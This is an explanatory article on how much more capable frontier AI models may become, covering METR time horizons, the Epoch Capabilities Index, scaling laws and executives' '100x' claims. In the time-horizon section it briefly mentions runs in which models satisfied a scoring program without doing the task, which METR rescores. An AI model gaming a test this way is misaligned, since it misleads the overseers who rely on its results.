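# How much more capable the next frontier AI models are expected to be, and whether uses for them keep pace

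## What makes one generation of AI models more capable than the last?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In December 2026 the leading public ones are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Each is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question or a folder of program code, into an output. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set these through training, in which computers adjust them bit by bit to improve the outputs.

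Developers release new models several times a year and often predict that the next ones will be far more capable, sometimes by a factor of 100. Such a figure is unclear unless they specify what will increase. It could be the computing power that goes into a model, the length of the tasks it can complete or its score on a test, and a hundredfold increase in some of these would be meaningless.

People commonly count AI progress in generations, the steps from one flagship model to its successor. The developer picks the name, and no standard fixes how much better a model must be to move from 4 to 5. The gains between versions vary on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research institute Epoch AI estimates for each model from its results on many benchmarks, or standard tests. For scale, GPT-5 scores 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 143.0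 and its Claude Opus 4.8 scored 157.7, a gain of 14.7 points without a change in the leading digit. Claude Opus 5 followed two months later at 161.6, only 3.9 points above Opus 4.8, and the two models' margins of error overlap. Anthropic also released two models named Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024, whose scores differ by 4.3 points. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 as three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, with scores from 161.1 down to 156.2.

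### Four sources of improvement

The first source is more computing power in pretraining, the opening stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. The model guesses the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a passage, and the training program corrects the model's parameters after each batch of guesses. Developers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, two to make the guess and about four to work out the correction. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, so by this rule its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Researchers often compare amounts of compute in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so 100 times more compute is two orders of magnitude.

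The effect of the extra operations is clearest in models that one developer built in the same way at different sizes. Meta did this with the first LLaMA models in February 2023. The smallest had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. The largest had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 13 times as much compute. In Epoch AI's table, the four sizes score 96, 100, 107 and 110, from smallest to largest. Researchers have fitted formulas called scaling laws to this kind of relation.

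The second source is better algorithms, which make each operation in training improve the model more. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, because the network routes each token to a few specialised blocks. By the rule of thumb, training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier. Yet it scored 133 on the ECI, against 129 for Meta's model. The margins of error overlap, and the two models also differ in their data and later training, so the comparison illustrates the effect but doesn't measure it exactly.

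Effective compute puts the two sources into one number:

effective compute = training compute × gain from algorithmic progress since a reference date

If DeepSeek-V3 only matched Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek's methods made each operation equivalent to about 11.5 of Meta's. With Meta's methods as the reference, the 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations that DeepSeek ran count as 3.8 × 10²⁵ effective operations. Under this definition, a developer that runs ten times as many operations with methods ten times as efficient raises its effective compute 100 times, even though it has only built ten times the hardware capacity or run the same hardware ten times as long.

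The third source is reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training that follows pretraining. The model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program makes the kind of steps that led to good results more likely. In January 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, which it made by training V3's pretrained network further, mainly with RL on mathematics and programming problems. R1 scored 139.7, about 6.6 points above V3, which had come out less than a month earlier. Because RL needs a grader, it works well in mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a new direction for research, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

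Some of R1's gain came from the fourth source, inference compute, which is the computing power a model uses while it works on an answer. R1 writes out long chains of reasoning before it replies, and V3 mostly did not. OpenAI sells Pro versions of its models that use more computing power on each answer than the standard ones do. GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 and GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7, a gap nearly as wide as the one between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. Tools have a similar effect. A model that can run the program it has just written can use the error message to fix a fault, instead of having to get the program right without testing it.

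A score therefore reflects a model's tools and budget as well as the model itself. Testers use "elicitation" to mean getting a model to show the ability it has. Differences in budget also complicate comparisons, since one model may lead at a dollar per task and trail at a hundred. In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham surveyed measures that account for spending. A new flagship usually draws on all four sources at once, and the makers of the leading closed models seldom publish how much each one contributed, so outsiders mostly have to judge the combined result.

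### The time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures a model's ability by how long a human expert would need for the tasks that the model can just about manage. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them as they do each task as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. The suite that METR used for most of 2026 held 228 tasks, each scored by a program. They ranged from jobs of a few seconds, through writing functions and training classifiers, to projects of more than 20 hours.

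Models then attempt the same tasks. METR connects each model to a scaffold, software that gives it tools and feeds the results of its actions back to it, tunes the setup on a small separate set of tasks, and runs every task in the main set six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the model satisfied the scoring program without doing the job, and rescore them. What remains is a table of successes and failures, to which METR fits a logistic curve. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human the time t, the curve is

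ln(p / (1 − p)) = A − B × log₂ t

where A reflects how able the model is and B how sharply its success falls off as tasks get longer. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. The time at which the curve crosses 50% is the 50% time horizon, and the 80% horizon comes from the same curve.

Suppose a hypothetical model has even odds of completing a two-hour task, and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. Its odds are then two to one (67%) at one hour and four to one (80%) at 30 minutes. Its 50% horizon is therefore two hours, and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. If its odds fell more slowly as tasks got longer, the two horizons would be further apart.

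Time horizons are easy to misread. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, and the model typically finishes them several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so the model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and varied from run to run on the rest. METR wants long tasks whose parts depend on each other, such as debugging a system in which each repair exposes the next fault. A thousand separate one-hour problems do not count as a 1,000-hour task, because they could be divided among a thousand workers. The human in the comparison is closer to a new hire than to someone who knows the project. Nearly all the tasks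 are software work with clear success criteria, so the horizon does not apply to office work in general.

Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, note in their reanalysis of METR's data that 29% of the tasks had no usable measurement of how long humans take, so METR relied on an expert's estimate. Measurements are scarcest for the longest tasks, which matter most for new models. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, it had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The horizons also depend on the curve fitted to the results. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the logistic curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR (2026) found in March that, for recent models, other reasonable curves cut the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. By May, METR was warning that its suite could not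 give reliable figures above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR released in November, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks.

Time has a true zero, so ratios of horizons make sense. A model with a horizon of 100 hours can do tasks 100 times longer than a model with a horizon of one hour, at the same success rate, but it is not necessarily 100 times more capable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) used the successes and failures of 26 AI models to estimate how hard each of the 228 tasks was for them, then compared that difficulty with the time the task takes people. METR's formula assumes a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of time. The reanalysis instead found a curve that is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so within that range, tasks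 that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The curve also predicted results on tasks held back from the fitting better than the straight line did, on all twelve of the paper's measures. Nobody yet knows the curve's shape for tasks that take weeks or months.

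### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index addresses a different problem, which is that old and new models have often taken no benchmark in common. Epoch AI finds that within about one to three years of a benchmark's release, the best models all score near the top and the test no longer separates them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates pupils' ability and the difficulty of the questions together. Half marks on a hard exam count for more than half marks on an easy one, and if enough pupils have taken both, an examiner can compare a pupil who took only the hard exam with one who took only the easy exam.

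For a model m and a benchmark b the formula is

score(m, b) = σ(s_b × (C_m − D_b))

C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and s its slope. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty should score 73%, two units above 88%, and one unit below 27%. With a slope of 3, a model one unit above should score 95%. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together came closest to reproducing all the scores. The public index used 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's mid-2026 overview. Because every new result enters the joint fit, an old model's index score can move slightly even when nobody has retested it.

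C and D appear in the formula only as a difference, so adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty changes no predicted score. Neither does multiplying them all by some factor and dividing the slopes by the same factor. Somebody therefore has to choose the scale's zero and unit. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero and its slope to one. For the public index, Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

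This makes the ECI an interval scale, so scores can be compared by their difference but not by their ratio. GPT-5's score is 1.15 times that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the public index, but 1.46 times in the original paper, where the two models have capabilities of 2.65 and 1.81. Neither ratio measures how many times better GPT-5 is. A claim that some future model will have 100 times the ECI of a present one would be meaningless, since the ratio depends on Epoch AI's arbitrary choice of zero.

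Differences between scores are more meaningful, though they too rest on assumptions. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 is the same advance as a rise from 140 to 150, but only if the same S-curve fits every benchmark and one number can summarize a model's capability. The second assumption is roughly true. When Ho and colleagues compared predicted with actual scores, Claude models tended to do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Developers can also train models with particular benchmarks in mind, which would inflate the index. Understanding what a score means in practice requires looking at results on individual tests. For example, GPT-5 mini at its medium setting, with an ECI of 142, solved 78% of a set of competition mathematics problems and 19% of FrontierMath, a much harder set.

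The two measures agree fairly well on which models are better. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Each additional point on the ECI therefore multiplies the expected horizon by about the same factor. When the index was new, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling. At that rate, a 100-fold increase in METR's time horizon, which takes between six and seven doublings, would correspond to a rise of about 33 points on Epoch AI's index, for example from GPT-5's 150 to 183.

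## Who has said that models will become 100 times more capable, and what did they mean?

The claim that AI will soon be "100 times more powerful" comes largely from a talk in Japan in September 2024, in which the speaker did not say what the number measured. Other technology executives have predicted 100-fold or 1,000-fold increases before and since. Those who specified what would grow meant computing power or model size, and none of them predicted a hundredfold rise in measured ability.

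### The "GPT Next" talk

At the KDDI Summit, a Japanese telecoms company's business conference, on 3 September 2024, the head of OpenAI's Japanese subsidiary, Tadao Nagasaki, said that the AI model called "GPT Next", which will come out sooner or later, will evolve by a factor of nearly 100, judging by the track record. This is a close translation of the Japanese sentence in a post on X, reproduced by the technology news site TechBriefly. The Japanese outlet ITmedia also reported the talk. Nagasaki added that AI grows exponentially, unlike conventional software. In the sentence about GPT Next, he did not specify how its evolution would be measured or which model he was comparing it with.

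Most English-speaking readers saw machine translations, which made Nagasaki's phrase about the track record ambiguous. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's lead Japan exec teases 'GPT Next'* has "based on past achievements", and Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI clarifies* (2024), a repost of a Mashable news article, has "based on past performance". Either could mean that the new model would perform 100 times better than past ones. In Japanese, the phrase gives Nagasaki's reason for expecting a factor of 100. DailyAI's *OpenAI Japan CEO talks about "GPT Next"* (2024) translated the phrase correctly but added a comparison with "its predecessors" that he had not made.

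His slide placed a "GPT-3 Era" in 2021, a "GPT-4 Era" in 2023, "GPT Next" in 2024 and "Future Models" in "202x". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says "GPT Next" timelines shared by OpenAI officials are just placeholders*, the slide was titled "OpenAI Vision", and its bars for GPT-3 and GPT-4 were fairly close in height, with a much larger jump to GPT Next. The slide could not have shown hundredfold steps to scale, because if the GPT-3 bar were one millimetre high, the GPT-4 bar would be ten centimetres and the GPT Next bar ten metres.

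Two days after the talk, Mashable published a clarification from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said that "GPT Next" was a figurative placeholder for how OpenAI's models could develop and that the graph was an illustration, not a timeline. The Decoder was unconvinced, because Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and an OpenAI researcher had both shown similar slides that May that also placed a much stronger model in 2024. The spokesperson made clear that GPT Next was not a product but did not specify what was supposed to grow 100-fold.

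Nagasaki most likely meant compute. OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold from one GPT number to the next, whereas no standard test had shown GPT-4 to be 100 times better than GPT-3. Some commentators at the time thought he meant effective compute, which also counts better methods and would make a 2024 release more plausible, but OpenAI never confirmed either reading.

Headlines presented the unspecified factor as a claim about ability, as in The Hans India's *GPT-Next 100 Times More Powerful Than GPT-4*. DailyAI's headline promised "100x more power", although its article conceded that it was nearly impossible to tell what Nagasaki was quantifying. The mistake is easy to make because "power" can refer to a computer's speed or to what a model can do. The confusion continued after the clarification. Seven weeks later, Android Authority's *A powerful AI model coming soon?* (2024)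 still described OpenAI's next model as potentially "100 times more powerful than GPT-4". Within a day, OpenAI confirmed that the model, code-named Orion, would not come out in 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI confirms its potential GPT-4 successor won't launch this year* (2024).

Nagasaki had a commercial reason to stress future growth. His job was to win corporate customers for OpenAI, and companies that expect the product to improve 100-fold have a reason to sign up early. He had run Amazon's cloud business in Japan until he joined OpenAI in April 2024. In the same talk, he cited 200 million ChatGPT users and named Apple, Coca-Cola and Moderna as customers. OpenAI listed the manufacturer Daikin, the online retailer Rakuten and Toyota Connected among its early Japanese clients.

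### Suleyman's forecasts

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, has given clearer figures and firm deadlines. In September 2023, when he ran the start-up Inflection AI, he told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that developers would be training models 1,000 times larger within three years, by September 2026. He also said that Inflection, with the compute it had, would reach 100 times the size of the current frontier models within 18 months, by March 2025. "Larger" usually refers to the number of parameters, but Suleyman tied the second figure to his company's computing power. Future Timeline's *AI training models will be "1,000x larger in three years"* (2023) kept his word "larger", avoiding the mistake that later headlines made in reporting on Nagasaki.

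The Inflection forecast looks implausible even on the company's own plans. Inflection was assembling a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a top speed of 989 trillion operations per second. Running them all for 90 days at 40% of that speed would have performed about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over three times the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ that Epoch AI estimates were used to train GPT-4. Reaching 100 times GPT-4's training compute would have taken the cluster more than seven years. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff, and Inflection stopped competing at the frontier.

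In that interview, Suleyman used the forecasts to argue that developers should not keep releasing each new generation of models for anyone to download. Inflection had received more than a billion dollars from investors, and he admitted that someone in his position had a conflict of interest in arguing this, but said he still believed he was right.

By 2026 Suleyman was running Microsoft's AI division. In an essay of 8 April, *The Exponential Compute Ramp*, he predicted "another 1000x increase in effective compute" by the end of 2028 (Suleyman, 2026). Researchers usually count better algorithms as part of effective compute, but Suleyman defines it as the number of calculations a computer actually performs during training. This is fewer than the chips' advertised speed would allow, because they spend time waiting for data.

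Suleyman's forecast of a 1,000-fold increase is far above the trend in his essay if it counts only calculations, as he defines it, but below the trend if it also counts efficiency gains, as the usual definition does. He writes that the training compute of leading models grew from 10¹⁴ FLOP in 2010 to over 10²⁶ in 2025, which is a little more than sixfold a year. At that rate it would grow about 150 times between April 2026 and the end of 2028. He also cites research in which the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Over the same period, that would multiply the gain by about 17, to roughly 2,500 times.

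Microsoft rents out computing power and designs its own AI chip, the Maia 200, which the essay praises several times. Yet Suleyman has also promoted a model for needing less compute. *Microsoft's AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI's* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that he told staff in October that Microsoft had outperformed OpenAI's flagship with a quarter of the computing power. A developer's compute alone is evidently a poor guide to how its models will compare with a rival's.

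### Claims about computers

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the University of Tokyo in February 2025 that Stargate, the company's new data-centre project, would have about 100 times the computing power of OpenAI's current computer. He did not say when. Developers divide such capacity between training, experiments and answering users' requests, so the next model will not necessarily get 100 times more training.

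OpenAI needed enormous sums for these projects, and some of its backers were also its suppliers. In September 2025, Nvidia announced a partnership under which OpenAI would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as those systems came online. Both companies gain when investors expect much more compute to produce much better models.

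Scott's presentation at Microsoft's Build conference in May 2024 was also about computers. He compared the machine Microsoft had built to train GPT-3 to a shark, the one for GPT-4 to an orca and the newest one to a whale. He did not say how many times larger each machine was than the last. Microsoft was then OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing power.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave figures that imply a much smaller multiple when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. He said the model was trained on about 100,000 of Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation, and that 400,000 were due to come online for whatever came next, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. That is four times as many chips, and somewhat more than four times the computing power if the new chips are faster. Epoch AI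 expects compute growth to slow because larger increases take longer to prepare.

### Claims about intelligence

In March 2026 the investment bank Morgan Stanley cited the belief of Elon Musk, founder of the AI developer xAI, that ten times more training compute doubles a model's "intelligence" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Morgan Stanley warns an AI breakthrough Is coming in 2026*). By that rule, 100 times more compute would make a model only four times as intelligent. Making it 100 times as intelligent would take between six and seven doublings, each requiring ten times more compute, for a total of more than four million times as much. The arithmetic is hard to apply because "intelligence" has no agreed unit. xAI also buys chips on a huge scale and needs investors to believe that they will pay off.

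OpenAI's executives made strong claims when they released GPT-6 Astra, but they didn't say how many times more capable models would become, and their claims can't be checked against a measurement. *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, calling the model a "generational leap" and Altman predicting that the next generation will be "sobering for everybody".

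The claims with a number, grouped by what the speaker said would grow, are as follows:

| What grows | Speaker and date | Multiple | Compared with | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | Altman, February 2025 | About 100 | OpenAI's computer at the time | None |
| Raw compute | Suleyman, April 2026 (he calls it "effective compute") | 1,000 | Early 2026 | End of 2028 |
| Number of GPUs | Huang, September 2026 | 4 | The cluster for GPT-6 Astra | None |
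| Model size | Suleyman, September 2023, on all developers | 1,000 | Models of 2023 | September 2026 |
| Model size | Suleyman, September 2023, on Inflection | 100 | Frontier models of 2023 | March 2025 |
| Undefined "evolution" | Nagasaki, September 2024 | Nearly 100 | GPT-4, on the slide | 2024 on the slide, "sooner or later" in the talk |
| Undefined "intelligence" | Musk, cited in March 2026 | 2 for every tenfold rise in compute | The model before the increase | None |

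### A hundredfold step for each GPT number

Altman also explained in his Tokyo talk where the factor of 100 came from. He said that when OpenAI relied on pretraining alone, each new GPT number meant very close to 100 times more, and each step brought some major new ability.

Estimates of training compute roughly support him. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, with 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI did not publish enough detail to calculate compute for GPT-2 and GPT-4 in the same way. Estimates for GPT-2 range from about 2 × 10²¹ to 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, so GPT-3 used about 80 to 160 times as much. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 65 times as much as GPT-3. If compute had then increased 100 times with each generation, GPT-5 would have taken about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP and GPT-6 about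 2 × 10²⁹.

Altman told the same audience that OpenAI had so far got to "maybe like a 4.5". On a scale where a whole step multiplies compute by 100, half a step multiplies it by ten, because two tenfold increases make a hundredfold one. That suggests about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released later that month. Journalists had expected this model, Orion, to be 100 times more powerful than GPT-4.

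Doubts about GPT-4.5 began before its release. In November 2024 the technology news outlet The Information reported that the model's development showed the improvement of GPT models slowing down, and connected this with OpenAI's new focus on reasoning models. The tenfold increase in compute did produce a better model than GPT-4, but an expensive one. OpenAI charged outside developers $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of its standard model, GPT-4o. In April 2025 OpenAI said that the much cheaper GPT-4.1 performed as well or better on many tasks, and in July it withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for developers.

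GPT-5 broke the pattern. In February 2025, Altman set out a plan to unify OpenAI's models so that users wouldn't have to choose between them (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman lays out plans for OpenAI's much-anticipated GPT-5*). The new number therefore marked a change in the product and was a poor guide to the amount of training. After GPT-5's release in August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that it had taken less training compute than GPT-4.5. Its training compute was therefore probably less than ten times GPT-4's, compared with 100 times under the old pattern.

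Even so, GPT-5 could do much more than GPT-4. Its time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, roughly 25 times the five minutes or so that METR estimated for GPT-4. Altman had given the main reason in Tokyo, where he said that reinforcement learning let much smaller models reach benchmark scores that OpenAI had once expected only from GPT-6. He said that OpenAI's first reasoning model had ranked around one millionth among the world's competitive programmers, and that o3 ranked 175th. He also warned that models trained this way did not get better at everything. They improved most at mathematics and programming, as DeepSeek-R1 did.

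Many users were disappointed with GPT-5 at first, and some missed GPT-4o so much that OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. Windows Central's *OpenAI might skip GPT‑6 entirely* recalls that Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, had predicted a plateau in GPT technology two years before the launch, while Musk thought the new model could be a serious threat to Microsoft. Doubts that human-level AI would arrive soon also spread more widely during 2025, according to an 80,000 Hours podcast episode. An update then explained why, in early 2026, many experts had suddenly begun to expect it sooner.

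GPT-6 Astra used far less training compute than its number would once have implied. OpenAI has not published the total, but the number of GPUs allows a rough estimate. Nvidia's Blackwell B200 chip can perform 2,250 trillion operations per second, according to figures in Suleyman's essay. If OpenAI ran 100,000 of them at 40% of that speed for 90 days, training took about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 35 times GPT-4's compute. The old pattern would have required 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, which would take the same cluster about 70 years. A longer run or faster, less precise arithmetic could raise the estimate several times, but it would still be far below that level.

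The estimate can also be used to check Suleyman's 2023 forecast, since Astra came out just as his three years ended. If by "1,000 times larger" he meant training compute, the increase of 35 times is far short. But if better algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months, developers' methods would have become about 23 times more efficient over the three years. Together, the two increases multiply effective compute by roughly 800, which is close to 1,000, though his figure was for how much larger models would be, not for effective compute.

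## What would 100 times more computing power buy?

Using 100 times more computing power for pretraining, with the same methods, would probably produce a slightly smaller gain in capability than the step from GPT-4o to GPT-5. That estimate comes from older models, and outsiders can hardly check it on newer ones because developers keep their training compute secret. The same increase appears to help less when it goes into reinforcement learning or longer answers.

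### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a formula that predicts the loss of a large training run from the results of many smaller ones. The loss measures how badly a model guesses the next token. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln p. The loss is 0 if the model gave the right token a 100% chance, 0.69 if it gave a 50% chance, and 2.3 if it gave a 10% chance. Researchers average the loss over a large amount of text.

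The best-known law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), for which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They fitted this formula to the losses:

L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E, estimated at 1.69, is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited data, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The other two terms make up the reducible loss. The first (A = 406.4) is the loss from having too few parameters, and the second (B = 410.7) is the loss from training on too little text.

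The team tested its findings by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Ten times as many of each would take 100 times the compute, since compute is proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens. The extra parameters would divide the first term by 10^0.34, or about 2.2, and the extra tokens would divide the second by 10^0.28, or about 1.9.

| | Chinchilla | Ten times larger, with ten times the data |
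|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 700 billion |
| Tokens | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5.9 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.163 | 0.086 |
| Total loss | 1.94 | 1.81 |

With 100 times Chinchilla's compute, the total loss would fall by about 6%, while the reducible part would halve, from 0.247 to 0.124. A second hundredfold increase would halve the reducible part again, to 0.062, but would require 10,000 times Chinchilla's compute.

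The loss also depends on how the developer splits the extra compute between parameters and data. If the developer put the whole increase into parameters, the loss would fall only to 1.87. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published an earlier scaling law and recommended growing models faster than their training data. DeepMind's previous large model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed it with a quarter of the parameters and about the same compute.

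The published constants were somewhat off. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data points from a chart in the DeepMind paper and refitted the formula. Their version has a higher irreducible loss (1.82) and larger exponents (0.35 for size and 0.37 for data). With these constants, the same hundredfold increase lowers the total loss by about 4% and the reducible part by 56%.

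### From loss to ability

Nobody can tell from a loss of 1.81 what a model will be able to do. The fall from 1.94 raises the probability that the model typically assigns to the correct next token only from 14.4% to 16.3%, but the gain compounds over a text, making a correct passage of 100 tokens about 200,000 times more probable.

Tasks with many steps magnify small improvements in a similar way. Suppose a model has a 3% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step. It will finish a 50-step task 22% of the time. If the risk halves to 1.5%, it will finish 47% of the time, while its success on a two-step task rises only from 94% to 97%. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that coding agents suddenly became useful in late 2025 because the chance of a mistake at each step had fallen far enough that delegating a well-specified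 job became faster than doing it oneself.

For two real models, Gopher and Chinchilla, the formula gives losses of 1.99 and 1.94, a difference of less than 3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.5% of the questions correctly, over seven percentage points more than Gopher.

Ho and colleagues measured the link between compute and their capability score, which underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. They used three families of Meta's Llama models, with four sizes in each. Within a family, capability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

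C = k × ln(F) + b

F is the training compute, b reflects the quality of the methods, and k, which averaged 0.168, is the return to scale. Multiplying compute by 100 adds 4.6 to its natural logarithm, so capability rises by 0.168 × 4.6, or 0.77. That is slightly less than the 0.88 gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5. On the public index, the gain would be about 18 points.

Ho and colleagues also fitted a formula that converts capability into METR's time horizon. It gives a horizon about 17 times longer for a capability gain of 0.77 units. Because k varied from 0.12 to 0.20 between the three families, the estimate ranges from about eight to about 30 times longer. None of these Llama models was a reasoning model, and the largest used less than 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so applying the result to the next frontier models is an extrapolation.

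*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), calls the question of how compute translates into capabilities "hard to answer". It leaves open whether exponential growth in effective compute will bring linear growth in ability, exponential growth or something in between. The answer depends partly on how ability is measured. With the Llama slope, every hundredfold increase in compute adds a fixed number of points to the index, which looks linear, and multiplies the time horizon by a fixed factor, which looks exponential.

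Plotting recent models' time horizons against their training compute would be the obvious way to settle the matter. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to build a forecast this way but found too little data. His audit covers 62 selected AI systems up to 12 August 2026, and only seven have both a compute estimate and a METR horizon. All 35 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have a compute estimate but no horizon. The 26 systems METR had measured are all closed, and 19 of the 27 closed systems in the sample have no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026.

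A line drawn through the seven points would not isolate the effect of compute, because algorithms, data and inference compute also improved or grew over the same years. The missing systems are also unlikely to resemble the seven, because developers choose what to disclose and have disclosed less over time.

Costa also found a problem with the horizons. Seven systems had results on both the old and new versions of METR's task suite, and their horizons were further apart on the new one. A hundredfold gap between two models on the old suite would become roughly 260-fold on the new one. With so few systems, the true increase could be anywhere from very slight to much larger. Still, part of any trend that combines results from the two versions may come from the change of test.

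Single models such as GPT-4.5 give a little evidence about what more computing power buys. A more recent example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from 2026, which gained about six months' worth of progress in three months on the company's internal version of the index. Over the next two months, progress returned to its earlier pace. Wiblin attributes the jump to a new and larger pretraining run, and expects something similar each time a developer trains its biggest model yet. He also repeats a rumour that Mythos has about five times as many parameters as Anthropic's Opus models. If he is right, a much larger pretraining run produces a one-off jump but doesn't change the pace of progress afterwards.

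### How much better methods add

Developers also improve their methods while they add compute. The usual figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), for which Anson Ho and another group of co-authors analysed hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell by a factor of 2.83 a year, which compounds to about 22,000 over the whole period. This means it halved every eight months, the same rate that Suleyman used. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two similar estimates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about four times a year in 2025, and researchers derived a rate of about three times a year from the falling prices of open models.

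Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the data behind the 2024 estimate capture only part of the quality of a developer's methods. If developers give the most compute to the methods they already know to be good, a statistical analysis can credit the wrong cause. Correcting for this could cut the estimated progress by about a factor of ten, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025).

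Gundlach and colleagues also tested the inventions directly. They replaced newer components of a small, modern Transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all of today's language models, with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most components individually improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, the leading type of network before the Transformer, improved efficiency by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with generous allowances for better data and other untested changes, the total stayed below 100, far short of 22,000.

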